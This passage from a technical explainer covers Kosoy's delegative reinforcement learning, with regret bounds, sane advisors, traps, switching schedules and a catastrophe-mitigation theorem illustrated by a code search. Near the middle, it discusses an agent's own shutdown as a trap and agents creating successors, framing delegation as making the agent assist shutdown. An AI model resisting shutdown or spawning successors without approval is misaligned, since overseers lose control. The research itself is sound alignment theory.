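The first term does not shrink as K grows. A learner that has dropped the true hypothesis might keep asking the advisor forever, and the theorem gives no bound for that case.

With suitable choices of η and T, a corollary bounds the regret under each hypothesis separately:

regret ≤ C · [N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + |A|) · (τ̄ + 1)]^(1/4) · (1 − γ)^(1/4).

The regret goes to zero as γ approaches 1, even though the environment may contain traps. It does so slowly because of the fourth root, and halving the bound requires a horizon 16 times as long. In units of reward, the loss grows like the horizon to the power 3/4. The number of questions grows only like the fourth root of the horizon, so a horizon 10,000 times as long requires about ten times as many questions.

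The theorem puts no penalty on asking questions, apart from the effect of the advisor's possibly poor choices, but in practice the advisor's time is valuable. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that its theorem, which predates this one, still holds with a penalty for each delegation. A fixed penalty should not change the rate in the later theorem either, because the total penalty would normally grow as the 1/4 power of the horizon, and the bound already allows the loss to grow as the 3/4 power.

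The 2019 theorem covers only regret against the optimal policy, but neither of the arguments about information requires the plans to be optimal. The designers could give each hypothesis a plan that follows some other reference policy, with an advisor who is sane relative to that policy. If the conditions of the relative switching inequality hold, the same four terms bound the average shortfall, with τ̄ measured for the reference policies.

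This relative form matters mainly when the reference policy differs between hypotheses. If the designers have a single baseline that they can run in any state, the reference policy is the same under every hypothesis. The learner can then copy the baseline without asking the advisor and have zero shortfall, but it never improves on the baseline. To do better, the learner needs plans that depend on facts it doesn't yet know, and it must use evidence to choose between them.

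### From a nearly rational advisor to a merely sane one

The theory began in 2017 with stronger assumptions about the advisor. In *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the learner can't see its rewards, so it has to infer which actions are good from the advisor's choices. The advisor knows the environment and the rewards, and may be a "soft maximizer", who picks better actions exponentially more often, at a rate β that must grow faster than the horizon to the power 2/3. The post gives an example with a fatal action, a harmless one that earns 0 and a good one that earns 1. If β is 100 at a horizon of 1,000 steps, the advisor takes the fatal action with probability below 10⁻⁴³, but takes the good action only about 1.1 times as often as the harmless one. In October 2017, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* replaced this advisor with the merely sane one, whose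 best action doesn't have to be the most likely. This required the learner to see its own rewards and the environment to be a finite MDP, and it raised the exponent of the horizon in the bound on lost reward from 2/3 to 3/4. The probability of a fatal action also now had to be exactly zero, not just extremely small. The 2019 article kept this kind of advisor and worked out how the bound depends on N, ε and τ.

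### How well the assumptions hold up

The test in step 3 depends on the difference between an action the advisor never takes and one it takes very rarely. Statistical models of human behaviour usually give every action some positive probability. Suppose such a model gave c a probability of one in a million under F. The learner would then conclude that the advisor might take c under both hypotheses. The first time it drew G, it would take c without asking, and if F were true, it would break the machine. The theorem excludes this case, because an advisor who might take a fatal action is not sane. But the designers have to make sure that, under each hypothesis, their models give the advisor's fatal actions a probability of exactly zero.

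The positive probabilities matter too. Suppose c is good, but the real advisor takes it only one time in ten, rather than one time in four as G assumes. The probability that the advisor never takes c in 14 delegations is then 23% instead of 1.8%. This makes the learner much more likely to settle for d forever, even though it was right about what c does.

In both cases the truth is missing from the list, and the theorem doesn't provide even a weaker guarantee for a list that is nearly right. By a simple calculation, if the real environment and advisor differ from some listed hypothesis by at most κ in the probability of any event on each step, the regret bound for that hypothesis worsens by at most about 2κ/(1−γ). With κ = 10⁻⁶ and a horizon of 1,000 steps, this is only 0.002. But the tolerable κ shrinks in proportion as the horizon grows, and the theorem needs very long horizons.

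With ten hypotheses, four actions, ε = 0.05 and τ̄ = 10, the corollary guarantees a regret below 0.1 only for horizons longer than about 6 × 10¹² steps, even if C is only 1. This is 193,000 years at one step per second. Over a horizon that long, the error in the hypotheses would be negligible only if κ were far below 10⁻¹³.

Most of this comes from N⁶. Doubling the number of hypotheses multiplies the regret bound by 2.8, and the horizon has to be more than 64 times as long to make up for it. The number of hypotheses also tends to grow quickly. If the designers are unsure about 20 separate yes-or-no facts, they need about a million hypotheses to cover every combination, which makes the factor N^(6/4) about a billion.

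Part of this factor comes from requiring a guarantee for every hypothesis. The theorem bounds the average regret, and the regret under a single hypothesis could be up to N times the average. A bound on the average may be enough for someone who considers all the hypotheses equally likely, and N⁶ then becomes N². In the same example, the required horizon falls to about 6 × 10⁸ steps, or 19 years at one step per second. Kosoy expects that other bounds are possible, for example in terms of the number of states and actions, and leaves them to future work.

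The algorithm may still perform well in practice. The calculation for G and F gave a regret of about 0.02 at a horizon of only 1,000 steps, so at least in easy cases the learner can do much better than the theorem guarantees. But neither Kosoy's article nor the two posts from 2017 contain experiments, so it is unclear how the algorithm behaves with dozens of hypotheses or with a human advisor. The designers also have to fix γ, η and T before the learner starts, so the guarantee applies only to the horizon they chose.

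### Longer lists and less knowledgeable advisors

The list of hypotheses can be infinite if the designers give up a definite rate at which the regret goes to zero. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* extends its result to a countable list, an infinite list whose entries can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. At each discount factor, the designers run the finite algorithm on an initial part of the list, including more entries as the horizon grows. The true entry is eventually included, wherever it is on the list, and from then on the regret goes to zero.

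How soon this happens depends on the position of the true entry. Even if all the other quantities stay fixed, the bound on a finite list keeps shrinking only if N⁶ grows more slowly than the horizon. With a horizon of 10¹² steps, the included part of the list must have well under 100 entries. If the true entry is number 5,000, the guarantee doesn't apply until the horizon is far longer.

*Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also proves that if some learner can drive its regret to zero under every hypothesis on a countable list, a Bayes-optimal agent can too. Designers could therefore use a Bayes-optimal agent instead of this algorithm. Such an agent always maximizes expected value under its own beliefs. It needs no separate rule for delegation, because it treats asking the advisor as one more action and weighs its consequences.

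By definition, the Bayes-optimal agent's average regret, weighted by its initial beliefs, is no higher than the other learner's, so it also goes to zero. A hypothesis with an initial belief of 0.01 contributes one hundredth of its regret to this average, so the regret under that hypothesis is at most 100 times the average and must also go to zero. For a hypothesis with a belief of one in a million, this may take very long. However, Kosoy (2019), in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, calls Bayes-optimality computationally intractable.

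Another objection is that a sane advisor has to know where every trap is, and real people are often unsure. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* considers an advisor who has only beliefs about the environment. If the learner treats these beliefs as well calibrated, it ends up doing about as well as the best possible policy, *judged by the advisor's beliefs*. The learner can do better than the advisor because it can work out and carry out plans that the advisor could not, but it doesn't end up knowing more about traps than the advisor does. If the advisor wrongly believes that c is probably fatal and never takes it, the learner will settle for d too. The post proves this for its nearly rational advisor, not for a merely sane one.

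There is some evidence that a bound doesn't have to depend on the number of hypotheses, N. Kosoy proves a bound that covers infinitely many hypotheses in the setting of imperceptible rewards, where the learner can find out how much reward it is getting only by running an experiment. The bound replaces N with two measures of how complex the set of possible reward functions is, and the regret shrinks roughly like (1−γ)^(1/3), which is faster than the fourth root. However, the theorem assumes that there are no traps, so the learner doesn't need an advisor.

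Kosoy suggests combining the two approaches to handle an agent's own shutdown, which is normally a trap because the agent can't act afterwards. If the advisor responds to a question by switching the agent off, and this makes sense under some reward function the agent considers possible, a delegating agent would assist with the shutdown. Creating another agent to carry on its work may also be irreversible, so the agent would need the advisor's example before doing that. Kosoy lists assumptions under which a regret bound for this combination seems plausible, but does not prove one.

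## Choosing how often to switch

Kosoy's learner draws a new hypothesis at the start of each block of T steps and drops any hypothesis whose belief falls below η. The designers have to choose T and η. The learner can lose more reward from switching when blocks are short, because the switching inequality allows a loss of about 2τ units of reward at the end of every block. But if the learner draws a false hypothesis, a longer block means it spends more time following that hypothesis's plan or asking the advisor about it.

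A high η makes the learner more likely to drop the true hypothesis. A low η lets hypotheses that are almost certainly false keep blocking actions, so the learner asks more questions.

### Balancing the four terms

The delegation theorem limits the average regret to a constant C times the sum of four terms:

ηN + τ̄/T + √((1−γ)T ln N/η) + (1−γ)T ln N·(1/ε + |A|)/η².

Suppose η shrinks like (1−γ)^x and T grows like (1−γ)^(−y) as γ approaches 1. The four terms then shrink like 1−γ raised to the powers

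x, y, (1 − x − y)/2 and 1 − 2x − y.

The whole bound shrinks only as fast as its slowest term, which is the one with the smallest power. The four numbers x, x, y and 1 − 2x − y add up to 1, so the smallest is at most 1/4. It equals 1/4 only if x and y are both 1/4, which makes the remaining power, (1 − x − y)/2, 1/4 as well. So T should grow as (1−γ)^(−1/4) and η should fall as (1−γ)^(1/4), which makes all four terms shrink at the same rate. If the horizon becomes 16 times as long, T doubles, and both η and the bound halve.

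The same reasoning gives the other factors. The designers can set the first, second and fourth terms equal, with τ̄ + 1 in place of τ̄ so that T doesn't come out as zero when τ̄ is zero. They can also replace 1/ε + |A| by 1/ε, which is at least half as large whenever ε is below 1/|A|. Solving for η and T gives

η = [(1−γ)(τ̄ + 1) ln N / (N²ε)]^(1/4)

T = [ε(τ̄ + 1)³ / ((1−γ)N² ln N)]^(1/4), rounded up.

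Blocks should be much longer when recovery is slower (larger τ̄), because the agent may lose more at each switch. When the list of hypotheses is longer, blocks should be shorter and η should be lower.

The fourth root arises partly from dropping hypotheses. If η could stay constant without risk, the designers would only have to balance τ̄/T against the third term. T would then grow as (1−γ)^(−1/3), and the bound would shrink as (1−γ)^(1/3).

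### A numerical example

With two hypotheses, ε = 0.2, τ̄ = 10 and a horizon of 100 million steps (1−γ = 10⁻⁸), the formulas give T = 314 and η ≈ 0.018. The table shows the four terms for these settings and some alternatives, with three actions and C = 1.

| T | η | Dropping the truth | Switching | Following a false plan | Delegating | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.018 | 0.035 | 0.333 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.38 |
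| 314 | 0.018 | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0.011 | 0.056 | 0.13 |
| 3,000 | 0.018 | 0.035 | 0.003 | 0.034 | 0.539 | 0.61 |
| 314 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.032 | 0.021 | 0.696 | 0.76 |
| 314 | 0.05 | 0.100 | 0.032 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.15 |

Long blocks raise the bound on the loss mainly because of delegation. In the proof, a whole block counts as lost if the lucky learner asks even one question in it, so making blocks ten times as long multiplies the loss from each such question by ten. Lowering η also raises the bound, because the delegation term grows as 1/η².

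The expected number of questions is of order ln N/(ηε), which is about 200. The exact information bound from the previous section gives about 500. If each question took a person one minute, 500 questions would take a little over eight hours, spread over 100 million steps. These figures apply to the imaginary setting in which the learner never loses the true hypothesis.

Kosoy's corollary bounds the regret for each hypothesis separately, at about 0.08 times the corollary's constant. The 0.08 is N times the size of one balanced term, so the constant must be large enough to cover the sum of several terms.

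At one step per second, a horizon of 100 million steps lasts about three years. If the constant were 1, the corollary would guarantee a regret below 0.1 for horizons longer than about 39 million steps, or 15 months. Because of the fourth root, a constant of 10 would make that minimum horizon 10,000 times longer, or more than 12,000 years. Kosoy doesn't give the constant, so we can't tell from the theorem which figure is closer to the truth.

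Easy problems need far fewer questions than these bounds allow. In the earlier example where action c is either good or fatal, the learner asked at most 14 questions and had a 1.8% chance of wrongly dropping the hypothesis that c is good. With η = 10⁻⁶, it would ask at most 49 questions, and that chance would be below one in a million. The number of questions in this example grows with the logarithm of 1/η, whereas the theorem has to allow for growth in proportion to 1/η. Designers who can simulate their own list of hypotheses may therefore find much better settings than the formulas give.

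### Schedules that adapt to experience

Other algorithms decide when to switch based on what the learner has done so far. UCRL2, presented in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010), changes its plan when it has doubled its experience of some action. *Learning Unknown Markov Decision Processes* (Ouyang, Nayyar and colleagues, 2017) combines posterior sampling with episodes that grow slowly. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Policy Advice* (Azar, Lazaric and Brunskill, 2013) presents an algorithm that chooses among supplied policies.

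In the table, t is the number of steps so far, S the number of states, A the number of actions, D the diameter, H a limit on the bias span and m the number of supplied policies. The losses are in units of reward and leave out constants and logarithms.

| Schedule | When the learner switches | Loss | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy's delegation | Every T steps | (horizon)^(3/4), against the optimal policy | A sane advisor and a list that contains the truth |
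| UCRL2 | When a visit count doubles | DS√(At), against the optimal policy | Every state can be reached from every other |
| Growing episodes | When a count doubles, or the episode is one step longer than the last | HS√(At), against the optimal policy, averaged over the prior | The agent can travel both ways between all states it can keep returning to |
| Supplied policies | When a policy's total running time doubles, or its results are too poor | √(mt), against the best supplied policy | The best supplied policy does equally well in the long run from any state |

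The last three losses grow with the square root of time. They come from environments where every mistake is recoverable, so they don't show that Kosoy's algorithm is inefficient at the harder task.

UCRL2 counts how often it has taken each action in each state. At the start of an episode, it picks the most favourable environment that fits its data and follows the best plan for it. The episode ends when it reaches a state where the count for the planned action has doubled since the episode began. A count can double only about 27 times in 100 million steps. With 10 states and 3 actions there are 30 counts, so the learner makes on the order of 800 switches. By comparison, Kosoy's schedule in the numerical example has about 318,000 blocks in one horizon.

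The designers choose a failure probability δ, and with probability at least 1 − δ, UCRL2's loss after t steps is at most 34DS√(At·ln(t/δ)). Jaksch and colleagues also prove that, for any algorithm, there are environments in which the expected loss is at least 0.015√(DSAt). With two states (S), three actions (A), a diameter (D) of 10 and δ = 0.05, the upper bound guarantees an average loss below 0.1 per step only after about 3.5 billion steps. So worst-case theorems commonly involve very long horizons, even without traps.

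UCRL2 would be a poor choice where a trap is possible, because it acts as if it were in the most favourable environment consistent with its data. An action it has never tried could have almost any outcome, including an excellent one, so this optimism encourages the learner to try it. In environment X from the first section, doing so would trap the learner.

Posterior sampling needs another rule because the sampled environment affects how long the episode lasts. At the start of an episode, the sampled environment and the true one have the same probability distribution given the data, so the learner's reward estimate is right on average. But some plans keep the agent in familiar states, where counts take longer to double. If the learner is too optimistic about those plans, their long episodes give its overestimates too much weight in the average.

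Ouyang and colleagues solve this by also ending an episode once it is one step longer than the previous one. The proof can then replace the episode's length with the previous length plus one, which is already fixed when the learner draws the hypothesis. This replacement adds an error of at most one unit per episode. If no count ever doubled during an episode, the lengths would be 2, 3, 4 and so on, and 100 million steps would contain about 14,000 episodes.

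In the proof, the changes in bias from one step to the next cancel within an episode except at the two ends, so each episode adds at most H to the loss. There are at most √(2SAt·ln t) episodes, so switching adds at most H√(2SAt·ln t) in total. The algorithm doesn't require H or the final value of t as input, but its prior must include only environments with a bias span of at most H and no lasting choice between separate groups of states, which rules out traps.

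### Choosing among supplied policies

The method of Azar and colleagues is closer to a baseline guarantee because designers can include the baseline among the m policies. The best policy in the set earns at least as much per step as the baseline in the long run, so a small loss against the best policy means at most a small loss against the baseline. The algorithm doesn't need a model of the environment, and the bound doesn't depend on the number of states or actions.

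The learner works in trials of 1, 2, 4, 8 steps and so on. Within a trial, it repeatedly picks the policy with the highest plausible average reward and runs it until the policy's total running time has doubled. If the rewards fall too far below the earlier average, the learner stops early and eliminates the policy for the rest of the trial. Eliminated policies return at the start of the next trial.

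The learner needs the bias span of the best policy to know what counts as too far, since a good policy may earn little while it recovers from the state another policy left behind. It doesn't know this span, so it uses a guess that grows with the length of the trial. If the guess is too low, the learner may eliminate the best policy, but a later trial corrects the mistake. Only the best policy's span affects the bound. If a policy with a much larger span gives results that don't fit the guess, the learner can discard it.

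Azar and colleagues recommend using the logarithm of the trial length as the guess for the span. The loss then grows roughly as √(mt), but the theorem applies only once the logarithm exceeds the true span. That takes about 22,000 steps for a span of 10 and 485 million for a span of 20. A guess equal to the fourth root would reach 20 after only 160,000 steps, but the loss would grow as t^(3/4).

Even with a span of 10, two policies and a failure probability of 5%, the bound guarantees an average loss below 0.1 per step only after about 5 billion steps. In practice the method can learn much faster. Azar and colleagues tested it in simulated square grids with four supplied policies, in runs of 100,000 steps. Its loss per step hardly changed as the grid grew, while UCRL2's rose sharply. The method's loss rose slightly at the start of each new trial, when the learner reconsidered every policy.

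The assumption about the best policy excludes the dangerous cases by requiring that policy to have the same long-run average reward from every state. The policy must therefore be able to recover from anything the other policies do. In environment X, the policy "always take a" violates the assumption because it earns 1 per step from the good state and 0 from the trap. A learner that tried "always take b" once could not return to the good state.

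### Handing over from a guide policy

In deep reinforcement learning, where neural networks represent the policy or its value, researchers usually hand control to the learner gradually and judge the schedule by experiment. *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) is an influential example. In each episode, a fixed guide policy acts for the first h steps and the learner acts for the rest. At the start of training, h is the full length of the episode. When the combined performance reaches a threshold, h decreases, so the learner takes over earlier each time until it acts alone.

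Jump-Start RL reverses the order of the hybrid policies in the switching proof, which copy the learner first and finish with the reference policy, so that the reference policy can recover from the learner's mistakes. In Jump-Start RL, no other policy takes over from the learner, and any damage it does is undone when the environment resets after the episode. The method therefore doesn't carry over directly to a system that can't reset.

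Its purpose is to help the learner find rewards that it would rarely reach by chance. Uchendu and colleagues cite an example in which a learner that mostly follows its current best guess, with occasional random actions, needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the episode length. With a guide, they prove that a simplified version can find a policy whose distance from the optimum is of order

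c·L^(5/2)·A·√(S/n),

where L is the episode length, n the number of samples and c a limit on how much more often the optimal policy visits any relevant state than the guide does. An episode twice as long then needs 32 times as many samples, which is a large increase but not an exponential one. The guide may choose bad actions, as long as it reaches the right states. However, the theorem is about the policy at the end of training and puts no limit on how much reward the learner loses on the way.

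In the experiments, Jump-Start RL helped most when the learner started with little data. In one medium-sized simulated maze, a four-legged robot trained on 100,000 recorded steps scored 32.8 after further practice with a standard method called implicit Q-learning, and 86.7 when Jump-Start RL was added. With a million recorded steps, the scores were 92.8 and 91.1, so the guide no longer helped. In a simulated task of picking up any object, with 20 demonstrations, a method called QT-Opt never succeeded on its own but reached 91% success with a guide. On a door-opening task with the full set of data, adding Jump-Start RL lowered the score from 50.2 to 28.5.

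Uchendu and colleagues also chose h at random in every episode. On the grasping tasks, the agent learned more slowly at first but ended at about the same level as with the gradual handover. They conclude that most of the benefit may come from starting in good states, and less from the order in which the learner meets them. But in the maze with 100,000 recorded steps, random switching reached only 56.2, so the schedule sometimes matters a great deal.

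Later work found the schedule hard to set. *Efficient Online RL Fine Tuning with Offline Pre-trained Policy Only* (2025), which proposes a rival method, reports that the original method was unstable on complex tasks such as a large maze, and attributes this to having to schedule the handover by hand. *Fine-Tuning without Performance Degradation* (2025) tests a variant with an adjustable tolerance that controls how readily h decreases. A large tolerance makes the handover fast, but performance may then get worse during training. The paper notes that the original method was designed to speed up learning, not to prevent this.

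Researchers have since tried to make the handover depend more on the learner's progress. *Adaptive Expert Guidance for Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an algorithm that learns how much control to give the expert. It hands over control in blocks and penalizes the learner for using the expert. The paper's theory predicts that the expert's share of control should fall as its advantage over the learner shrinks. The experiments compare this method with Jump-Start RL and fixed schedules on 34 tasks. *Vision-Language-Action Jump-Starting for Reinforcement Learning Robotic Agents* (2026) starts with a teacher model that turns images and instructions into robot actions, then removes the teacher's influence once the learner improves reliably.

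*An Agency-Transferring Model-Free Policy Enhancement Technique* (Bolychev, 2026) comes closer to a guarantee. Its method requires a baseline that reaches a set of goal states and stays there with high probability, and it gradually transfers control to the learner. Under stated assumptions, the paper proves a lower bound on the probability that the learner reaches the goal on its own. This protects one important outcome of the baseline, but a learner could reach the goal as reliably as the baseline and still earn less reward.

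### Why the delegation schedule must know γ

An algorithm is anytime if it works without knowing the horizon in advance. UCRL2, the growing episodes and the trials of supplied policies are all anytime, but Kosoy states that the delegation algorithm is not. The problem lies in T and η rather than in the plans, because each plan is optimal at every γ above some threshold.

Suppose the designers keep T = 314 and η ≈ 0.018 from the numerical example, but the horizon is 10¹² steps. The terms for following a false plan and for delegating almost vanish. The other two terms don't depend on γ, so with C = 1 the sum stays at about 0.067, whereas the right settings would reduce it to about 0.013. If the horizon is only a million steps, the delegation term rises to 5.6 and the bound gives no information.

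The learner could probably lengthen its blocks over time, as Ouyang and colleagues do. Changing η during the run is harder, because a learner that lowers η later can restore the hypotheses it dropped but can't undo a fatal action it took in the meantime.

Without traps, restarting solves the problem. The learner runs the algorithm with settings for some short horizon, then restarts with settings for twice that horizon, and so on. If a run of length h loses about h^(3/4) units of reward, all the runs together lose only about 2.5 times as much as the last one. Each restart may begin in a bad state, but the learner loses only a limited amount of reward while recovering, and 100 million steps need only 27 doublings. Jaksch and colleagues also use restarts to handle an environment that changes a fixed number of times. The learner's loss then grows as t^(2/3), as long as the diameter always stays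 below a known limit.

### Restarting when traps exist

If the environment has traps, early runs can do damage that no later run can repair. Measuring each run's regret from its starting state would hide this damage, as episodic regret does.

In a single run, the chance of dropping the true hypothesis is at most η(N−1). For the two hypotheses in the numerical example, this bound is 1.8% with settings for 100 million steps and 18% with settings for 10,000 steps. If the learner starts with 10,000 steps and doubles the horizon each time, η falls by only 16% per restart. If each run carries the full risk, the bounds add up to 110%, so the total no longer limits the chance of dropping the true hypothesis.

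Starting at 100 million steps and doubling each time gives a total risk of 11%. If each horizon is 10,000 times as long as the last, η falls to a tenth each time and the total risk is 2%, but the learner then spends very long periods with settings meant for a different horizon. The total can never be lower than the risk of the first run.

No sequence of restarts removes this floor. Suppose a learner that doesn't know γ has probability p of ever entering a trap that lowers long-run value by d. As γ approaches 1, its regret can't fall below pd. For the regret to vanish at every long horizon, p must be zero, so the learner can't take the calculated risks that Kosoy's algorithm relies on.

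A learner that never dropped a hypothesis would avoid those risks, and it would work in the example with action c. It would take c on its own only after seeing the advisor take it, so it could never break the machine. If c were fatal, it would ask about c less and less often. If c were good, it would eventually see the advisor take it, though an unlucky start could delay this a long time. Kosoy's proof doesn't cover such a learner, because the proof requires a belief of at least η in every live hypothesis.

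If the horizon is uncertain, designers who worry most about permanent loss should choose the settings for the longest plausible one. In the numerical example, settings for 10¹² steps reduce the chance of dropping the true hypothesis to 0.18%, but they raise the limit on the expected number of questions from about 500 to about 5,000. If the system runs for only 100 million steps, the theorem no longer gives a useful guarantee about its reward, but the risk of dropping the true hypothesis remains low.

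## When the baseline itself takes small risks of disaster

A sane advisor takes only safe actions, so it cannot delay even briefly when a disaster is pending. Suppose a corroded valve bursts with probability 0.001 on each step until someone replaces it. The plant earns 1 per step unless the valve bursts, which ruins the plant permanently. Replacing the valve now gives a long-run value of 1, and waiting one step first gives 0.999, so waiting is unsafe. If an advisor replaces the valve with probability 0.01 on each step and otherwise waits, there is a 9% chance that the valve bursts first.

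This advisor isn't sane, because it doesn't take the best countermeasure on every step, so the delegation theorem doesn't apply. The general allowance for slightly unsafe actions doesn't help either, because it can grow to δ/(1−γ), which is above 1 whenever the disaster would usually happen within the horizon. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, Kosoy ultimately has preventing catastrophes in mind, so a further result from 2017 weakens the condition on the advisor.

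### Safe, dangerous and corrupt states

Kosoy's model divides states into three groups. In a *safe* state, no disaster is pending. In a *dangerous* state, a disaster is pending, but the rewards and the advisor's judgement are still largely reliable, whereas in a *corrupt* state they are not.

A mitigation policy never moves from a dangerous state to a corrupt one, and once it reaches a safe state it stays among the safe states. If it also reaches a safe state from every dangerous state with probability 1, the average number of steps this takes is its expected mitigation time m. Kosoy's definition requires this average to be the same from every dangerous state, but the proof only needs m to be an upper bound on it.

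The leak rate δ describes how often things go wrong in the meantime. In a dangerous state, the probabilities for the next state are a mixture:

true probabilities = (1 − δ)·(altered probabilities) + δ·(anything at all).

"Anything at all" includes ruin and corruption. The advisor's behaviour in dangerous states is a mixture of the same kind. The advisor follows an altered rule with probability 1 − δ and may do anything, even something fatal, with probability δ. Neither mixture applies in safe states.

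The new condition applies to this altered advisor in the altered environment, where the leak no longer exists. The advisor must follow a mitigation policy there and, in every uncorrupt state, be ε-sane relative to a reference policy that leads out of danger. The reference policy must also be optimal in the *real* environment at the chosen γ, so the final guarantee applies to regret in the real environment, including the leak.

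Without the leak, the valve never bursts, so waiting leaves the long-run value at 1 and the hesitant advisor meets the condition for any ε below 0.01. To judge which actions are safe, Kosoy replaces the ordinary rewards with 0 per step in dangerous and corrupt states and between ½ and 1 in safe states. An action that reduced the chance of reaching a safe state would therefore be unsafe even if the dangerous states had high ordinary rewards.

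### How the proof pays for the leak

The learner works with the altered hypotheses, as if no leak existed. The altered advisor is sane relative to the reference policy, so the relative version of the delegation theorem applies. By the reaching-time bound, τ is less than 3m plus a constant for the safe states. The learner's shortfall in the altered environment is therefore of order (mα)^(1/4), where α = 1 − γ.

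To turn this into a guarantee about the real environment, the proof must also limit how long the learner stays in danger, because every step in danger carries a risk of about 2δ, half from the environment and half from the advisor. A small shortfall doesn't limit that time by itself. If the plant earns 1 per step with either the old valve or the new one, a learner that believes the old valve can't burst has no reason to replace it.

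Kosoy solves this by including every hypothesis on the learner's list twice. The ordinary copy halves all rewards. The urgent copy halves rewards only while the learner is in danger. Once the danger is over, it sends a special signal and gives a full reward of 1 at every step. The learner can't tell the copies apart before the signal, so to do well in the urgent copy it has to leave danger quickly in both. The real environment never sends the signal, so the learner behaves there as it does in the ordinary copy.

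Let W be the number of steps the learner spends in danger. In the urgent copy, the learner's value is at most ½ + ½·E[γᵂ], and the reference policy's value is at least γᵐ. If the shortfall is at most ρ, then

1 − E[γᵂ] ≤ 2ρ + 2(1 − γᵐ) ≤ 2ρ + 2mα.

Discounting at rate α has the same effect as an accident that happens with probability α on each step, so the left-hand side is the probability that such an accident happens before the danger ends. A leak is δ/α times as likely on each step. When δ is at least α, the probability of a leak before the danger ends is therefore at most about δ/α times as large:

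2ρδ/α + 2mδ.

The real and altered environments differ only if a leak occurs, so this probability limits the extra loss, up to a constant factor. Putting (mα)^(1/4) in place of ρ and adding the shortfall in the altered environment gives Kosoy's theorem:

regret is of order max(δ/α, 1)·(mα)^(1/4) + mδ.

The theorem holds for each hypothesis on a finite list. Kosoy treats ε, the number of hypotheses and all properties of the safe states as fixed, and absorbs them into a constant without computing it.

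### When the bound is informative

The ratio δ/α is the leak rate multiplied by the horizon. If the ratio is below 1, the danger matters little, because the disaster would probably come so late that it is heavily discounted. If the ratio is far above 1, ignoring the danger loses nearly everything.

The table uses a mitigation time of 100 steps and a horizon of 10¹² steps (α = 10⁻¹²), with the constant set to 1. The third column assumes a reward of 1 per step until the disaster and 0 afterwards.

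| Leak rate δ | δ/α | Value if nobody removes the danger | Bound on the learner's regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹³ | 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.003 |
| 10⁻¹² | 1 | 0.50 | 0.003 |
| 10⁻¹¹ | 10 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 100 | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1,000 | 0.001 | None (above 1) |

The theorem is most useful in the third and fourth rows, where the danger would destroy most of the value and the bound is still below 1. This range ends where δ/α reaches (mα)^(−1/4), which is about 316 here. Raising that limit tenfold would require a horizon 10,000 times as long.

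The range is narrow because the proof allows the learner so much time in danger. With these numbers ρ is about 0.003, so the learner could spend more than six billion discounted steps in danger without violating the bound in the urgent copy, while the reference policy needs 100. The leak has to be rare enough for the learner to survive that long.

The term mδ is the risk during the reference policy's mitigation. It does not exceed the first term if m is shorter than the horizon, and in the table it is at most 10⁻⁷.

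### Searching for a code

Kosoy illustrates the theorem with a search for a secret code, a string of n zeros and ones. At each step, the agent can press 0, press 1, or delete the last character. Once the string has n characters, pressing 0 or 1 submits it. The right code permanently ends the danger, and a wrong one immediately causes the disaster. Every step spent typing or deleting also carries a probability δ of disaster. The reward is 1 per step before the disaster and 0 after it. Kosoy classes the disaster state as safe in the sense that nothing is left to prevent there.

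The advisor types at random, pressing each key with probability ⅓ while the string is incomplete, but can recognize the code. When the right string is complete, the advisor submits it with probability ε and otherwise deletes a character. When a wrong string is complete, the advisor submits it with probability only δ.

The learner draws one of N candidate codes and types it without asking, because the advisor might press any key on an incomplete string. When the string is complete, the learner delegates, because under the other hypotheses the altered advisor would never submit it. If the advisor deletes a character, the odds on this candidate are multiplied by 1 − ε. The learner then retypes the character and delegates again, until a new block begins or it drops the candidate.

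Typing the right code takes n steps and submitting it takes one more. An agent that starts from a wrong string may need about twice as long because it must first delete characters. Kosoy ignores such constant factors and sets m = n, with α of order n⁻⁶ and δ of order n⁻⁵. Then δ/α is of order n and (mα)^(1/4) is of order n^(−5/4), so their product is of order n^(−1/4). This product bounds the learner's regret. It also bounds the probability of disaster, because a disaster would typically strike after about n⁵ steps, early in a horizon of n⁶ steps, and would destroy most of the value.

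The optimal policy types the code immediately and has a disaster probability of order n⁻⁴. The advisor alone has to search on the order of 2ⁿ strings, with a risk of at least n⁻⁵ on almost every step. At n = 40, with all constants set to 1, the advisor causes a disaster within about 100 million steps on average, but there are 1.1 trillion strings, so its chance of finding the code first is below 0.01%.

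The bound for the learner is 0.40 at n = 40. It falls to 0.1 only at n = 10,000, where the horizon is 10²⁴ steps, or about 32 million years at a billion steps per second. Halving the bound again requires a code 16 times as long and a horizon about 17 million times as long.

The learner could do far better than this. Suppose it has ten candidates and ε is 0.25. It could type each candidate in turn and ask the advisor up to 50 times about each. At n = 40 this takes fewer than 2,000 steps, the advisor almost certainly submits the right code when it appears, and the total risk of disaster is about 0.002%. Kosoy's algorithm works differently, but this example suggests that the bound is very loose here, like the other worst-case bounds in the theory.

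### Where the learner's advantage comes from

The calculation also shows how much the learner depends on its list of candidates. In Kosoy's example, the number of candidates N stays fixed as the code length n grows, while the advisor types at random among all 2ⁿ strings. If the learner's list contained every possible string, it would have no more information about the code than the advisor has. Any learner would then have to try a large share of the strings, because nothing gives a hint about the code before it is found. The bound would also be too large to be useful, since the corresponding bound for an ordinary sane advisor grows like N^(3/2), and N would be 2⁴⁰ even at n = 40.

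Still, the result shows that a learner can be far safer than the advisor it relies on, which the earlier theorems could not establish. An advisor who types at random, hitting each correct key with probability ⅓, has less than one chance in 10¹⁹ of typing a given 40-character code without a mistake. But the learner can build a long plan from steps that the advisor would each take fairly often. The learner has to use its own hypotheses to work out which steps to combine, and the advisor judges whether the finished plan is right.

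Kosoy compares this with alignment researcher Paul Christiano's proposal for an approval-directed agent, which chooses actions by how highly its overseer would rate them. In this comparison, a string is a plan of action that the advisor may approve or reject. Kosoy's agent instead treats approval as evidence about consequences and still plans for those consequences.

### What the advisor still has to get right

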